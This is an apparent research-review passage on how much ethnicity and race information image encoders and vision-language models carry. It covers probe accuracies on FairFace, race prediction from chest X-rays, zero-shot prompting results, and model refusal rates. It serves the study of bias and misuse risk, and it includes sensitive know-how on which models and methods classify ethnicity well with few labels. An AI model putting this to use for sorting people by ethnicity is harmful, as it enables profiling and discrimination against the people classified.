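The highest probe score described here, the 95.84% in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, is also for four categories. The labels come from VMER, a set of celebrity photographs in which three annotators from different ethnic backgrounds voted on each person's ethnicity. VMER is 76.0% "Caucasian Latin", 12.4% East Asian, 6.8% African American and 4.8% Asian Indian. The researchers do not report whether the 500 people they drew from it had the same mix. If they did, always guessing the largest group would have scored 76%, and the best probe made about one sixth as many errors as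 that.

The 95.84% average is a strong result, but a probe that labelled every Asian Indian person wrongly and everyone else correctly would score 95.2% on the same mix. With 100 test people in each round, about five would be Asian Indian. The 95.84% is also the best result among 41 models and five types of classifier, and choosing the best of so many combinations inflates it slightly.

### How few labels are enough

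FairFace has far more labelled faces than a small user would collect. Deshpande, Wang and colleagues (2022) used only 500 in an appendix to *Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations for Causal Effect Estimation with Unstructured Proxies*. They wanted to know whether a photograph could stand in for missing facts about someone in a statistical study, so they checked what CLIP embeddings reveal about a person.

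They first compressed each embedding with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which embeddings vary most, without using labels. Then they trained a small neural network on the compressed embeddings of 500 faces and tested it on 100 others. With five numbers per face, it predicted ethnicity with 58% accuracy and gender with 94%. With 50 numbers, accuracy was 77% for ethnicity and 95% for gender.

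This was a nonlinear probe. Deshpande and colleagues do not state how many ethnicity categories they used, so the chance level is unknown, and with only 100 test faces, the true accuracy behind the reported 77% could easily be anywhere from 69% to 85%. Still, the five-number result is striking. Compression without labels is not designed to preserve ethnicity, so if five numbers carry a good deal of it, ethnicity must be correlated with some of the largest differences between face embeddings.

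| Study | Training data | Categories | Accuracy | Always naming the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radford and colleagues | FairFace training images | White, non-White | About 93% | 81% |
| Ali and colleagues | About 85,000 faces | Seven | 71% to 74% | 19% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 500 faces | Not stated | 58% to 77% | Unknown |
| *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* | 400 people, ten photographs each | Four | Up to 95.84% | 76%, if the sample matched VMER |

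The rows do not form a curve of accuracy against number of labels, because the categories, photographs and encoders differ between rows. Measuring that curve would require training probes on one encoder with, say, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled people, and testing them all on the same set of people. A network trained from scratch on the same samples would give a second curve. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy would show how many fewer labelled people are needed with the encoder, which is a direct measure of uplift.

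*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) provides one data point for such a comparison, though for a face-recognition network. Training only a new layer with four ethnicity outputs on top of the frozen network gave far stronger results than training a deep network from scratch. A face-recognition network has already learned to tell people apart, so a general encoder may save fewer labels.

A probe is a poor choice when there are only a few labeled examples. Radford and colleagues found that performance on ordinary image tasks fell when they went from prompting CLIP with no examples to fitting a linear classifier on a few. This is probably because the classifier has 512 weights per category, so many settings of the weights fit a handful of examples perfectly, and most of those work poorly on new images. A category name gives a better starting point, so a user with five photographs per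 group may do better with a prompt.

### Encoders that did not learn from captions

Most of the figures above are for CLIP, whose training data includes many captions that mention people, so they may not apply to other encoders. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) studied three older networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. These were trained to sort ImageNet images into categories of animals, objects and so on, with no categories for race.

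Krug and Stober trained linear probes on successive layers of each network to sort FairFace faces into 126 groups, one for every combination of seven races, nine age bands and two genders. Probes on the middle layers fitted the training images well, and in two of the networks very well, but the probes did much worse on held-out images in every case. Krug and Stober conclude that the networks encode these attributes, but not strongly enough for a linear classifier to separate new faces reliably.

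The probe's poor result on new faces may reflect its size as much as anything about the network. Krug and Stober trained on at most 115 images per group, or about 14,500 in total. A probe on the full output of ResNet50's second layer would have needed 101,154,816 weights, so they shrank each layer's output before fitting. But at the ResNet50 layer they examined most closely, even the shrunken output has 100,352 numbers per image, which makes 12.6 million weights for 126 groups. With hundreds of weights for every training image, a probe can memorise the whole training set. The task also mixes race with age and gender, so it yields no separate figure for race.

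Some of their findings are still useful. Age stood out more than race in all three networks. When the probes misclassified race, they mostly confused Latino, White, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, as people do. The groups were easiest to separate in the middle or late-middle layers and hardest at the input and the final output. Anyone who downloads the weights can attach a probe to any layer, so a developer who tests only the final layer may underestimate how well the model separates the groups.

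DINOv2, an encoder from Meta, learned from images without captions or category labels. The biometric benchmark measured how well its embeddings match faces without further training. The researchers set a threshold at which 1% of pairs showing different people would wrongly pass as the same person. On a standard set of web photographs, 25% to 31% of pairs showing the same person passed for the four sizes of DINOv2, against 84% to 97% for CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

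So DINOv2's embeddings are much less organised around faces, but a probe might still work on them. Direct comparison counts every number in the embedding, while a probe can give most of its weight to the few that matter. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), linear probes on DINOv2 recovered patients' sex from medical images with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.99, depending on the setting.

For SigLIP, Girrbach and colleagues report 87.3% on 20,000 test images, but this is not a probe score because they trained a new output layer alone for one pass through the data and then trained the encoder as well. Scores do not carry over between encoders or between generations of the same encoder, so a developer with a model like DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 has to measure that model's score directly.

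### What can inflate a score

The most common mistake in evaluating these probes is to put photographs of the same person in both the training and test sets. That person's ethnicity label is the same in every photograph and the embeddings are close together, so a probe that has fitted one photograph will probably classify the others correctly. If a probe correctly labels 70% of people it wasn't trained on, but 20% of the test photographs show people from the training set and it labels all of those correctly, its measured accuracy will be 76%.

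Making sure no one appears in both the training and test data is tedious. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of the traces of gender and ethnicity in face-recognition embeddings, trained on 8,631 people from one collection and measured ethnicity leakage on 10,877 people from another. Before measuring, it dropped 552 people who shared a name with someone in the training set.

Many face datasets don't identify the people pictured, so a random split can put the same person in both the training and test sets. This can happen with UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) grouped the UTKFace images with a face-recognition model, treated each group as one person, and repeated its tests on a split that kept each group together. Deshpande and colleagues tested CLIP on randomly chosen images, so some overlap may have raised their score. FairFace doesn't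 identify people either, so overlap may also have raised the 74% result, though repeats are probably rarer among strangers' Flickr photographs than among pictures of celebrities.

Differences in background and camera can also mislead a probe. General encoders represent walls as well as faces, so a probe could separate Uyghur from Han portraits by the colour of the wall, as the network in the earlier example did. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, demonstrated this problem with birds. They prompted CLIP to tell land birds from water birds, then erased the backgrounds and tried again. In all three versions of CLIP they tested, accuracy rose for birds in the wrong setting, such as a water bird on land, and fell for water birds on water.

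Better training examples can make a linear classifier rely less on such shortcuts. Dai and Joshi also trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings for each of 29 facial attributes, such as narrow eyes or straight hair, that were unevenly spread between men and women. They gave extra weight to rare combinations of gender and attribute. For more than 25 of the attributes, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the worst-scoring combination.

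This requires knowing what the shortcut is and having pictures in which it does not hold. For ethnicity, the obvious candidates are lighting, image compression and national portrait styles. Two checks help when nobody knows which of these the probe is using. A researcher can blank out the face and probe what is left, since any score above chance must then come from the surroundings. They can also test the probe on a collection from a different source, as Khan and Fu did with fine-tuned classifiers.

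### Whether the encoder deserves the credit

A probe is itself a trained model, so a large enough one can learn to recognise ethnicity more or less on its own, from almost any input. Its score is then weak evidence about the encoder, and releasing the encoder adds little to the risk.

Researchers who probe language models use control tasks to check for memorisation. A control task for faces gives each person a random label, the same in all their photographs, and trains an identical probe to predict it. No pattern links faces to random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising people. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If both are 90%, memorisation alone could explain the result on real labels. On people outside the training set, accuracy on random labels will be at chance, which is another reason to test on them. The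 control is most useful for results like Krug and Stober's, where the probe has millions of weights, because it measures how much the probe could have memorised.

Description-length probing looks at how fast a probe learns as well as how well it does in the end. Imagine that two people both have the embeddings of 10,000 faces, and one of them must send the other the labels. With seven equally common categories, each label costs $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, or about 28,000 bits in all. But the sender can transmit a first batch of $t_1$ labels at full price, after which both people train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to shorten the next. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label it considers almost certain costs nearly nothing. They retrain after every batch. The total cost over $m$ batches is

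$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in batch } i+1 \mid \text{embeddings})$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. Two encoders may both end at 74%, one after 500 labels and the other after 50,000. The first has a far smaller $L$, and is far more useful to someone with few labels. In effect $L$ compresses the whole curve of performance against labels into one number.

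The other comparison is with baselines that don't use a trained encoder. One is the same network with random weights. Its embeddings still carry some information about brightness, colour and coarse shape, so a probe on them may well beat chance. Whatever the trained encoder scores above that is due to its training. The other baseline is raw pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so a seven-way probe on it needs 1,053,703 adjustable values, nearly 200 times as many as a probe on a 768-number embedding.

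Krug and Stober's input-layer probe, which was roughly a test of raw pixels, could not separate the groups. It was probably not a fair test, though, because they shrank every layer to at most 8 by 8 values per channel. An input with three colour channels would keep at most 192 numbers.

These checks guard against scores that are too high, but a linear probe can also score too low. *FairSplit* (2026) divided frozen CLIP embeddings into a part meant to hold a sensitive attribute and a part meant to be free of it. On the second part, a linear probe reached 50% to 64% balanced accuracy, but a small neural network with two hidden layers recovered the attribute in every setting. A misuser could also use a nonlinear probe, so for safety purposes the linear probe's score is a lower bound on what the embeddings reveal.

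### Decodable or used

An attribute is decodable if a probe can predict it from the embeddings. The model may still not use that attribute, in which case changing it would not change the model's own output.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* reports how well a probe on DINOv2 predicted a patient's age and, separately, how strongly a disease score correlated with age among patients without the disease. In one setting, the probe explained 34% of the variation in age, and the disease score's correlation with age was 0.30. In another, with a larger DINOv2 model, the probe explained 73%, but the correlation was only 0.16. The settings used different images, so this is not a clean comparison, but it fits the study's general finding that the amount of demographic information a model encodes did not predict how much its disease scores relied on that information.

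Deshpande and colleagues describe a model that did use the information in an embedding. They took data from an American experiment on class sizes and replaced the columns for each pupil's gender and ethnicity with CLIP's embedding of a photograph of a different child of the same gender and ethnicity. Their model's error in estimating the effect of small classes was 34.0 points with the columns, 40.7 without them and 33.7 with the embeddings. The increase from 34.0 to 40.7 is only about two standard errors, and the embeddings restored gender as well as ethnicity, so the share of the improvement due to ethnicity is unknown. With a different estimation method, deleting the columns and adding the embeddings both made almost no difference.

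Krug and Stober call a layer biased if its activations separate the groups. That isn't enough to show unfairness in an audit, since a model can encode information about race that never affects its decisions, and they acknowledge that whether such a difference does harm depends on the task. Someone who suspects that an image-search tool ranks people by race should change the race-related part of the embedding and check whether the ranking changes.

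An encoder can be repurposed for ethnic classification even if it never relied on ethnicity, because whoever attaches the classifier decides what the embeddings are used for. A developer could show that race has no effect on any of a model's intended outputs and still publish embeddings from which a probe predicts race with 74% accuracy.

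## Race decoded from medical images

People routinely sort faces by ethnicity, so an image encoder unsurprisingly preserves the cues they use. Medical images are a harder test because radiologists generally assume that race does not show in an X-ray, and the labels come from patients' self-reports, not from someone looking at the picture. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models* tested this assumption.

 

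Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. According to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a logistic regression on features from a frozen X-ray model predicted demographic attributes better than the radiologists did.

### What X-rays and scans reveal

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict self-reported race from five kinds of image. The chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital), CheXpert (Stanford) and a private collection at Emory University in Atlanta. The table gives the AUROC for identifying Black patients, first on held-out images from the same collection and then on images from a different one.

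| Images | Same collection | Different collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

(For hand X-rays, which came from only 691 people, the paper gives 0.91 in one place and 0.87 in another.)

A network might get such scores by detecting something correlated with race, such as body weight or heart disease, so Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from these proxies without the image. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density 0.54. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. The image networks scored about 0.95 for Black patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and 0.94 to 0.96 after the team clipped the brightest pixels to suppress bone, which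 tends to be denser in Black patients.

When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with equal disease distribution, its AUROC was 0.75, far above chance but well below the main figures. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop. They also concede that several weak proxies combined could partly explain how the models detect race. Their checks show that no single proxy they tried is enough to explain it, but the proxies may still contribute.

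Networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. Noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks also predicted race well when trained on images filtered to keep only fine texture, which the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. In most cases, predictions from one ninth of the image were almost as accurate as those from the whole.

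### How much a disease classifier carries

Those networks were trained to predict race, so their scores measure the information about race in the images. An encoder trained for another purpose may keep only part of that information. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert images, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. A network trained on race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher.

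The team then repeated the probe on other networks. A disease network trained only on White patients scored 0.77 to 0.79, as did a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Learning to detect disease therefore added no measurable race information, and much of the signal is available even from an untrained network. Publishing a disease classifier seems to add little capability for this task, because an old photograph classifier works about as well.

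Glocker and colleagues show how a classifier can contain race information that it doesn't use. For example, if an embedding has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the disease score could be $x_1 + x_2$ while race depends on $x_1 - x_2$. A probe could then predict race perfectly from the embedding, but changing $x_1 - x_2$ while keeping the sum fixed wouldn't change the disease score.

They found hints, but no strong evidence, that their classifier used race. Resampling the test patients to equalise race, age and disease rates removed a racial gap in how often the model declared patients healthy. A gap remained for pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. The model caught 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Statistical tests also linked race to the model's effusion score. Mislabelled cases could produce the same pattern, and resampling cannot correct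 for them.

### Foundation models and linear use

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data for others to adapt, and they include general image encoders. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models on 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Four of the models, including CLIP and DINOv2, had learned from everyday images. Linear probes separated Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90, averaging 0.83.

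To measure use, the team predicted each embedding from the patient's race with a linear regression and subtracted the prediction:

$$\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a)$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings, $a$ is the attribute and $\hat{X}(a)$ is the part of the embeddings that a linear function of $a$ can predict. Kim and colleagues then retrained the disease classifier on $\tilde{X}$. If the classifier had relied on the linear race signal, its accuracy should fall. On average the AUROC fell by 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which the embeddings encoded less strongly than race (0.774), lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. They found that the size of the drop depended mostly on how closely an attribute was associated with the disease, and hardly at all on how well a probe could read it.

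Removing race barely changed how unequal the disease classifiers' accuracy was. Their AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.071 on average before the removal and by 0.070 afterwards. Kim and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in how diseases and labels are distributed among the groups. These results come from one hospital with many intensive-care patients, although a limited check on another collection gave a similar result for race.

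Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, tried a cruder removal method on two medical models, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP. They trained small neural networks to predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type, deleted the 10%, 20% or 50% of numbers in each embedding that most influenced the prediction, and trained again. The AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the change for ethnicity was negligible.

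If the entries were normally distributed and each carried independent, equally strong information about race, deleting half of them would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to about 0.93. A much smaller fall means that the deleted entries largely duplicated others, so deleting entries one by one is a poor defence. Kim's team instead removed a direction that runs through all the entries, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) covers a stronger method of that type.

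### When a linear probe fails

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, audited six image-text models trained on medical images, including chest X-rays. They predicted race from the embeddings in three ways, keeping each patient's images within one split of the data. The nearest-neighbour method predicts race from the labels of the training images with the closest embeddings. The table gives the average AUROC.

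| Model | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The linear probe alone would have missed the race information in BioViL's embeddings, which the neural network detected. Nearest neighbours did badly almost everywhere, probably because the method weights every number in an embedding equally, so differences in disease or posture outweigh the faint difference in race.

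It is less clear why the linear probe failed. The information may be there in a form that no weighted sum can use. For example, two numbers could each be +1 or −1, always with the same sign in one group of patients and with opposite signs in the other. If both numbers average zero in each group, every weighted sum of them has an AUROC of 0.5, but a small network can separate the groups perfectly by checking whether the signs match.

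Alternatively, the probes may have been badly fitted, because training can stop well short of the best weights. MedCLIP's linear probe scored only 0.59 on sex, while nearest neighbours scored 0.71 and the neural network 0.94, which suggests a poor fit. Kim and colleagues rescaled the embeddings before probing, and all six of their models scored at least 0.71 on race with images from the same hospital.

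Kim's team also has better evidence for the first explanation. After they subtracted the linear race signal, a small neural network still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.91, higher than the linear probes' average before the subtraction. A poorly fitted linear probe can't explain that result. Both explanations are reasons to try other probes when a linear probe scores near chance in a pre-release test.

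Plots are even less reliable. Sourget and colleagues compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, coloured the points by race, and found no visible pattern. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) shows how such plots can mislead. It studies a model that matches photographs of the back of the eye to patients. Plots of the model's embeddings did not clearly separate patients by ethnicity, and the paper describes the embeddings as having limited power to predict demographic variables, but it also reports an AUROC of 0.933 for a logistic regression on four ethnicity classes.

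### Where the signal comes from

The most mundane explanation is that racial groups attend different hospitals or are imaged on different machines, and the networks pick up on those differences. For chest X-rays, the evidence is mostly against this. Gichoya and colleagues' networks could predict race across hospitals, and also when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

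Results differ for other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but did worse on race and transferred poorly between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks used known confounders to predict race. For brain scans, *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) separated anatomy from contrast, the part of an image's appearance that depends on how the scan was made. Contrast helped predict demographic attributes within one dataset, but predictions based on it often fell to chance at other sites. Predictions based on anatomy transferred better.

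Exposure settings and the patient's position probably explain part of the chest X-ray result. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, and other patients standing, with the beam entering from behind. If the mix of positions differs between racial groups, a model can use position as a clue to race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that such settings affect race prediction and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias.

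Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a disease classifier on frontal views only, with one image per patient and random flips and rotations. A race classifier trained on the frozen network then had an AUROC of 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues measured 0.78 to 0.80 by a similar method. The studies also differ in training-set size and in the groups they include, so it is unclear how much of this large difference comes from the choice of views.

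Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the CheXpert figure further, to 0.593, with almost no loss in disease detection. Blacking out everything but the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.566, but made the disease classifier noticeably worse on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, both changes made little difference to race prediction. Some of the signal therefore lies outside the lungs, which agrees with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that the rest of the image predicted race better than the lungs did.

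Anatomy is the hardest explanation to settle. Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal to any body part, and could not check whether some bone remained visible after they clipped the bright pixels. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed anatomical structure by keeping only the count of pixels at each shade of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen, race was still predictable. But shades of grey depend on both tissue and exposure, so this result does not show whether the signal comes from anatomy or exposure.

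### From X-rays to faces

Patients in these studies reported their own race, so the annotator disagreements that limit accuracy on faces have no direct equivalent here. An AUROC of 0.98 on X-rays therefore does not predict how well a model would classify perceived ethnicity. The categories are also broader. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic and Native American patients, and Kim's probes only had to distinguish Black from White patients, which is much easier than FairFace's seven-way choice.

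The effects can also be too small to help a misuser. An AUROC of 0.623, where guessing would score 0.5, could reasonably worry a hospital about hidden bias across thousands of diagnoses, but it would be nearly useless for picking out individuals. The networks that scored above 0.95 needed large sets of X-rays with race labels, which few people outside hospitals and research groups have. Someone sorting strangers at a gate can photograph their faces, where the cues are visible and a linear probe usually finds them.

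## Ethnic classification by prompting, without training

Unlike a linear probe, prompting requires neither labelled faces nor the skill to write a short training script. The user types category names or a question, and a model trained on images and text returns an answer. The results depend heavily on the wording, and some models return a refusal, but the best downloadable models now score within a few points of published probes on FairFace.

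### Matching a face to a word

Zero-shot classification picks the category name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. In CLIP a second network, the text encoder, embeds the names, usually within a short sentence such as "a photo of a" followed by the name. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(z, t_k) = \frac{z \cdot t_k}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

Here $z$ is the image embedding and $t_k$ is the embedding of the sentence for category $k$. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths.

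Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and a face had the embedding (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The sentences for categories A, B and C have the embeddings (1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (0, 3, 4), with lengths 3, 3 and 5. Their dot products with the face embedding are 8, 7 and 11. Dividing each by the lengths of the two embeddings gives similarities of 0.89, 0.78 and 0.73, so the answer is A. C had the largest dot product only because its embedding is longer.

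In practice the similarities are much closer together. Programs usually multiply them by about 100 and turn them into probabilities with the same formula that a probe uses. Similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22 become 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If rewording a prompt raises the second similarity by 0.02, the second label becomes the answer.

### CLIP's results and the choice of names

OpenAI researchers tested prompting on FairFace in 2021, with the six non-White groups merged into one. Prompting correctly classified 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of non-White faces, while the linear probe scored about 93% on both. Since roughly 19% of FairFace is White, prompting classified about 85% of all faces correctly, only four points better than labeling every face "Non-White".

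The scoring method may explain part of the imbalance. If CLIP chose among seven group names and the researchers then merged the answers into White and non-White, a White face could be misclassified in six ways, but an East Asian face only by being labelled "White". Random guessing would then score 14% on White faces and 86% on the others. Web captions also seldom mention that someone is White, so the word is probably a poor match for White faces.

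The program always returns the closest name on the list, however badly it fits. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace photographs and a list of 14 race-and-gender names, four animal names and three crime-related names such as "thief". CLIP matched about 14% of Black faces to an animal name, compared with less than 8% of faces in every other group. It matched 24.9% of White faces, 16.4% of Black faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces to a crime-related name.

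The team then added the word "child" to the list. With the same photographs and model, the share of children aged three to nine matched to an animal or crime-related name fell from 35.0% to 4.3%.

Similar category names also reduce accuracy. When OpenAI's researchers asked CLIP to match 515 surveillance-camera images to captions, it was right 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when they added a nearly correct caption, such as one with the wrong colour of car. "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian" are similarly close, so a seven-way choice is much harder than a four-way one.

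Two tests on computer-generated faces fit this pattern. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used four race categories and 1,832 faces. Prompted CLIP scored 95.3%, nearly matching FairFace's own classifier at 95.7%. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, used six categories, and CLIP scored 84.8% to FairFace's 92.8%. Both tests probably overstate CLIP's accuracy, because the correct label is the race named in the image prompt, and FLUX, a generator used in both tests, itself processes prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

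The wording around the category name also matters. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) compared ten wordings for classifying gender, an easier task than classifying ethnicity. No wording was best for every encoder and both genders. Averaging the embeddings of all ten made the results steadier but not consistently better.

### More training data, different labels

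Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, studied how such labels change as the training data grows. They tested 14 openly published CLIP-style models, trained either on LAION-400M, the 400 million captioned images that Girrbach's team annotated, or on a successor with 2 billion. The photographs were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. The people pictured had classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latin or White. The possible labels were "human being" and the seven harmful names from OpenAI's experiment.

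The 14 models cover five network designs, three of which exist at both data sizes. The table gives the share of men each model labelled "criminal".

| Model | Training images | Black | Latin | White | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 400 million | 89.0% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 41.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 2 billion | 49.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 400 million | 99.5% | 98.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
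| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 2 billion | 79.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 400 million | 12.4% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 2 billion | 77.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 28.9% |

With more data, the label became rarer in the two smaller models and far more common in the larger one. For men, though, much of the rise in the larger model came from one insult replacing another. Among Black men, the share labelled "criminal" rose by more than 60 percentage points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by one. The larger model more clearly got worse for women, as the share labelled "human being" fell by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. In the smaller models, "human being" became more common in every group.

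The comparison between large and small models includes only one large design, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that training settings such as batch size probably influenced the results. They also warn that a different list of names or a different sentence could easily reverse the findings. One possible source of the association with crime is the LAION-400M dataset, where Girrbach and colleagues found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, are disproportionately linked with crime-related content.

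Birhane and colleagues also ran a small race test, replacing the harmful names with eight race-and-gender categories. OpenAI's CLIP labelled 23 of the 56 Latina women as Asian women. The large model trained on 400 million images mislabelled 7 of them this way, and the one trained on 2 billion mislabelled 10. The number of Latino men mislabelled as Asian men rose from 4 to 6 out of 52 between the same two models. Birhane and colleagues present this as another harm that grows with scale, but an increase of three women and two men is too small to establish a trend.

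### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model, so a user can ask a question about a picture and get a written answer. Most are autoregressive, meaning they write the answer one piece at a time from left to right. Diffusion models start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over several rounds.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compared the two kinds on 1,988 FairFace photographs, 284 from each of the seven groups. For each face, the model picked one of seven lettered options. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine models, on crops that included some of the background. Random guessing would score about 14%.

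| Group | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Dream-VL (diffusion) | LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | MMaDA (diffusion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 90% | 87% | 92% | 95% | 52% |
| East Asian | 92% | 87% | 94% | 96% | 32% |
| White | 80% | 84% | 79% | 62% | 35% |
| Indian | 70% | 76% | 76% | 49% | 24% |
| Middle Eastern | 58% | 54% | 48% | 24% | 21% |
| Latino | 54% | 39% | 52% | 12% | 2% |
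| Southeast Asian | 42% | 51% | 36% | 5% | 0% |
| All | 69% | 68% | 68% | 49% | 24% |

The two best models, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, are downloadable and fairly small, with about eight and seven billion parameters respectively. They performed worst on the groups whose labels annotators also dispute most.

Disputed labels can't explain all the errors, because the models erred in different directions. With crops tight around the face, LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, which has the same image encoder and training procedure but a different language model, labelled Latino faces mostly as Indian (37%) or White (24%). The language model must therefore account for much of the difference. This makes a wrong written answer weak evidence that the encoder has lost the distinction, and a developer who tests only by asking questions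 will probably underestimate what a probe could find.

The area around the face also affected the answers. With the looser crop, the older model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 24% to 52% on Latino faces but dropped from 80% to 62% on White ones. Hair, clothes or background may have given real clues, or may just have made the model more likely to answer "Latino".

### When a model declines

The diffusion models never refused and always answered with one of the seven labels. Other models do refuse, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to describe their results.

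*Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studied language models guessing race and gender from names, separates three measures. Coverage is the share of cases that get a usable label, conditional accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct, and total accuracy is the product of the two. A model that labels 60% of people, 90% of them correctly, has a total accuracy of 54%, so a benchmark that counts refusals as errors makes it look much less capable than it is.

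Refusals probably lowered GPT-4o's score on *FaceXBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of face understanding that includes questions about race. GPT-4o scored 46.9% on the "bias and fairness" questions, where random choice scored 24.7%. The researchers found that the model had often declined to answer, which they attributed to its safety training.

*VISTA* (2026) measured how often six vision-language models refused questions about people in photographs, though the questions were not specifically requests to name an ethnicity. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and their rates varied by group. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, typically with a statement that one should not judge by appearance. Phi-3.5-Vision's rates ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian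 people. A refusal rate that differs by group means that the model is responding to people's appearance even when it declines to describe them.

Models can refuse more firmly when asked directly for ethnicity. *VISTA* has no equivalent test, but *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested plainly worded requests on voice recordings from seven ethnic groups, and GPT-4 refused every time. This result may not carry over to pictures.

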